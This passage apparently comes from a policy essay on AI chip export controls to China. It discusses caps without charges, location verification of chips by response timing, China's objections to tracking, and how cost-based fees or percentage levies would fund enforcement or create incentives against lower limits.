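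The main functions of compute governance don't depend on charging for chips. A cap, for example, needs a limit and a way to count against it. Moolenaar proposed a cap with no charge in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). BIS would let companies sell China chips only slightly better than the best that Chinese firms can make in commercial quantities, and would also limit China's total computing power. The threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved, so American sellers could keep some of the market without giving China a large advance.

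Verification needs technology and staff. The simplest method checks a chip's location by timing how long it takes to answer a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Egan said this was already possible, perhaps without major changes to existing chips. The check is most useful for chips sold to countries other than China, because it would reveal smuggling routes. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for a bill to require such checks, argues that they would let the United States approve more exports with less risk.

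China may resist that kind of verification more than it resists a charge. After an American official suggested that chips could contain location tracking, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had security risks, and Nvidia said its chips had no "kill switches and back doors".

A cost-based fee could pay for some of this work. If a location check cost $5 a chip, a fee on the 580,000 H200s that the Commerce Department approved would raise $2.9 million, one-thousandth of what the 25 percent duty would have raised on them. The fee could cover checks on the payer's chips and the review of its application. It probably couldn't cover pursuing smugglers, because that benefits the public as a whole. Congress would have to pay for that from general taxes.

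Percentage charges don't fund chip controls unless Congress directs the money there. The research charges on weapons went into the Treasury's general fund, and the Defense Department could not spend them without a separate appropriation. The 25 percent duty works the same way, so it doesn't pay for more BIS inspectors.

A levy could also make agreements between countries harder to reach. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit China to 50,000 imported accelerators a year. With a levy of $5,000 a chip, the American government would earn $250 million a year, and halving the limit would cost it $125 million a year. The levy would therefore give it a financial reason to resist a lower limit.

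Even a modest fee can create a smaller version of that conflict. The State Department counts only approvals when calculating an arms exporter's fees, so its office earns $1,100 from an application only if it grants the license. If Congress allowed BIS to charge for chip licenses, it could avoid this by making the fee due on application and the same whatever the decision.
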